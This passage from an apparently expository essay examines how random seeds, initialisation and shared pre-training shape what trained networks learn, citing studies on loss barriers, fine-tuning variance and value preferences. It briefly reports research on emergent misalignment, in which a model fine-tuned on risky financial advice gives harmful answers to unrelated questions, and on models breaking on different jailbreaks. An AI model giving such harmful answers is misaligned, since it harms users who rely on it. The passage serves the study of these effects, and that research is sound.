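| DPO | 785 | 2,219 | 152 | 348 |
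| IPO | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

With β = 0.1, even a margin of 152 gives a DPO loss below one in a million, so the loss provides almost no basis for ranking the four runs. IPO brings the runs much closer together, but only in the gap between the two answers in each pair. It doesn't determine how the model treats answers outside those pairs.

Users can't reliably detect this kind of ambiguity by asking one model the same question repeatedly. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models incomplete task descriptions. The models' programs became less consistent on average, but for a large fraction of tasks the models kept to one interpretation, even across 25 samples. Each set of samples came from a single model, so another training run might have produced a model that consistently followed a different interpretation.

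### One altered weight

Even when the best function is unique, separate training runs may not reach the same solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a change can separate two runs. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied the network at a chosen step, and slightly altered the copy. They then trained both networks on the same images in the same order, with all other randomness held fixed, and checked for a loss barrier between the final weights.

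Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, producing a barrier took a disturbance about a tenth the size of the network's original random weights. The seed seems to have most of its effect almost immediately.

The barrier could have arisen between two equivalent networks that differed only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues tested this by matching the neurons, and the barrier stayed as high as before. They concede that a better matching method might lower it. But the pairs with higher barriers also had less similar representations, which a reordering of neurons can't explain. Wider, shallower networks and a more gradual start to training made runs more stable, but using both didn't remove the barriers.

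A barrier between two networks doesn't measure how differently they behave. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to similar accuracy, and they note that networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples. The experiment is firm evidence that networks don't converge on the same weights, but weaker evidence that they don't converge on the same function.

It also makes a recent study of training order harder to interpret. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

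Within 10,000 steps of the final phase, 16 of the 20 pairs met the test for matching behaviour, which required both networks to reach at least 97% accuracy and to be within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed, with an average CKA of about 0.86 over two layers. In five pairs that trained for 50,000 steps, the average was 0.81, so longer training had not made the representations more similar. At 10,000 steps, the two networks in a pair gave different answers to 2.7% of images, a high rate for networks that each got only about 1.5% wrong.

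Both networks seem to hold the information needed for the task. Mutlu froze each one and trained a new classifier on its internal activity. The two training histories gave almost the same accuracy with 500 labelled images per digit, but differed by about 0.6 percentage points with 50.

The study doesn't measure ordinary variation between runs. The networks in a pair start from identical weights, so initialization can't explain the gap between them. But Kwok and colleagues' result suggests that almost any early difference could lead two such networks to different solutions. Mutlu reports no pairs that learned the digits in the same order with the images shuffled differently, and no CKA scores between networks with the same order and different seeds. If those pairs also scored about 0.86, the order of the digits would have no special effect. The experiment does show that a long period of identical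 training need not make two representations identical, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the order.

What a model learns from a reward depends on its earlier training as well as the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) started with two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one saved at the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other saved just 5 billion tokens into the next stage. It then trained both on the same answers with the same randomly assigned rewards, and the outcomes differed.

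### Does a shared start settle it?

A defender of convergence can reply that most of these experiments use small networks or narrow data, whereas developers now train large models on broad text and then adapt copies of a single pre-trained model. Larger scale, broader data and a shared starting point should each reduce how much the solution depends on the random seed, but their effects need to be tested separately.

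Broader data helps if it includes examples where the features disagree. Suppose the first feature is the right one, and the two disagree in 1% of training examples. The loss for (4, 0) stays at 0.018, while the loss for (2, 2) rises to 0.025 and for (0, 4) to 0.058, so the three no longer tie. If the features disagree in only one example in 10,000, the losses differ by at most 0.0004. A larger collection of text will contain more such examples, but their share of the average loss may not grow.

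The evidence on how model size affects agreement is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models came back into agreement more than smaller ones did during pre-training, and van der Wal and colleagues saw few outlying pre-training runs. But in fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task, a larger model can vary more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. After the researchers allowed for chance variation from the finite test set, the figures were 0.21 and 2.08.

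This result is enough to show that bigger networks don't always vary less, but it doesn't show that larger models have more good solutions to choose from. Fine-tuning BERT is known to fail badly in some runs on some datasets, and a few such failures would widen the spread. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

Shared pre-training has stronger support. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks could withstand disturbances orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks could. More pre-training generally made image classifiers more stable, but language models didn't follow the same pattern. When the group fine-tuned versions of BERT saved at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the 2-million-step version had the highest barriers on two of the tasks. Longer pre-training also made OLMo less stable in some cases when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

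Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide the best evidence that a shared starting point can determine behaviour well outside the training data. They studied how training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell, looking for a run in which the model fitted the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

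The researchers found no schedule that was meaningfully better, and the apparent differences shrank as they collected more answers. The training data contained no instructions about the unrelated questions, so the runs' agreement on them must come from the starting model and the inductive bias of fine-tuning. The researchers can't tell whether the runs reached one minimum or several that all cause the same problem. The evidence is also limited because they varied the schedule rather than the seed, and most of it comes from one model and one dataset.

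Other safety measurements change with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models fine-tuned five times each on the same data. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. When a model samples its replies at random, some of that gap can come from the sampling.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated every post-training stage with three seeds, for three models and five sequences of methods. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score, which measures the values expressed in a model's answers, ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. DPO gave the lowest variation in all three models. This is compatible with the wide variation in DPO's margins in the other experiment, because a margin can grow from 152 to 2,219 without changing which answer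 the model prefers.

Sharing a pre-trained model removes much of the variation among the models trained from it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 models the same safety training and found that their patterns of refusal correlated at 0.984 when they came from one pre-training run, but at only 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same data. Agreement among models that share a pre-trained model therefore doesn't show that the task would have led a second pre-trained model to the same behaviour. Models built on the first also inherit whatever behaviour its random seed determined.

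Researchers have little data on how large this inherited share is for the biggest models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning is so expensive that studies rarely compare several seeds, and pre-training costs far more.

### The parts that stay fixed

Even in a messy task, training usually settles some questions. The 100 copies of BERT all labelled the same 6,526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples correctly and the same 526 incorrectly, though some of those 526 arguably had faulty labels themselves. On these inputs, the training data and the shared starting model largely determined the answer. But the same copies varied widely in how they labelled examples in which the subject and object were swapped.

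*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly found that the seed affected some properties of a model's answers more than others. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the training recipes they compared. They estimated that confirming even their largest improvement, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each recipe. Yet the models from all three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

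Language and length probably vary less across seeds than accuracy does because every training example shows which language to use and roughly how much to write, so training immediately penalizes a run that gets either wrong. Whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer depends on many rarer skills. Three seeds are too few to show that language and length never vary, but the contrast with accuracy is clear.

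Frequent examples don't guarantee consistency, however. The share of replies that left out the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three seeds, although a format seems as easy to specify as a language. Training directly on the missing behaviour can sometimes narrow such a gap. In another model from the same study, more training on the format reduced the share of replies without an answer line from 70% to 26%.
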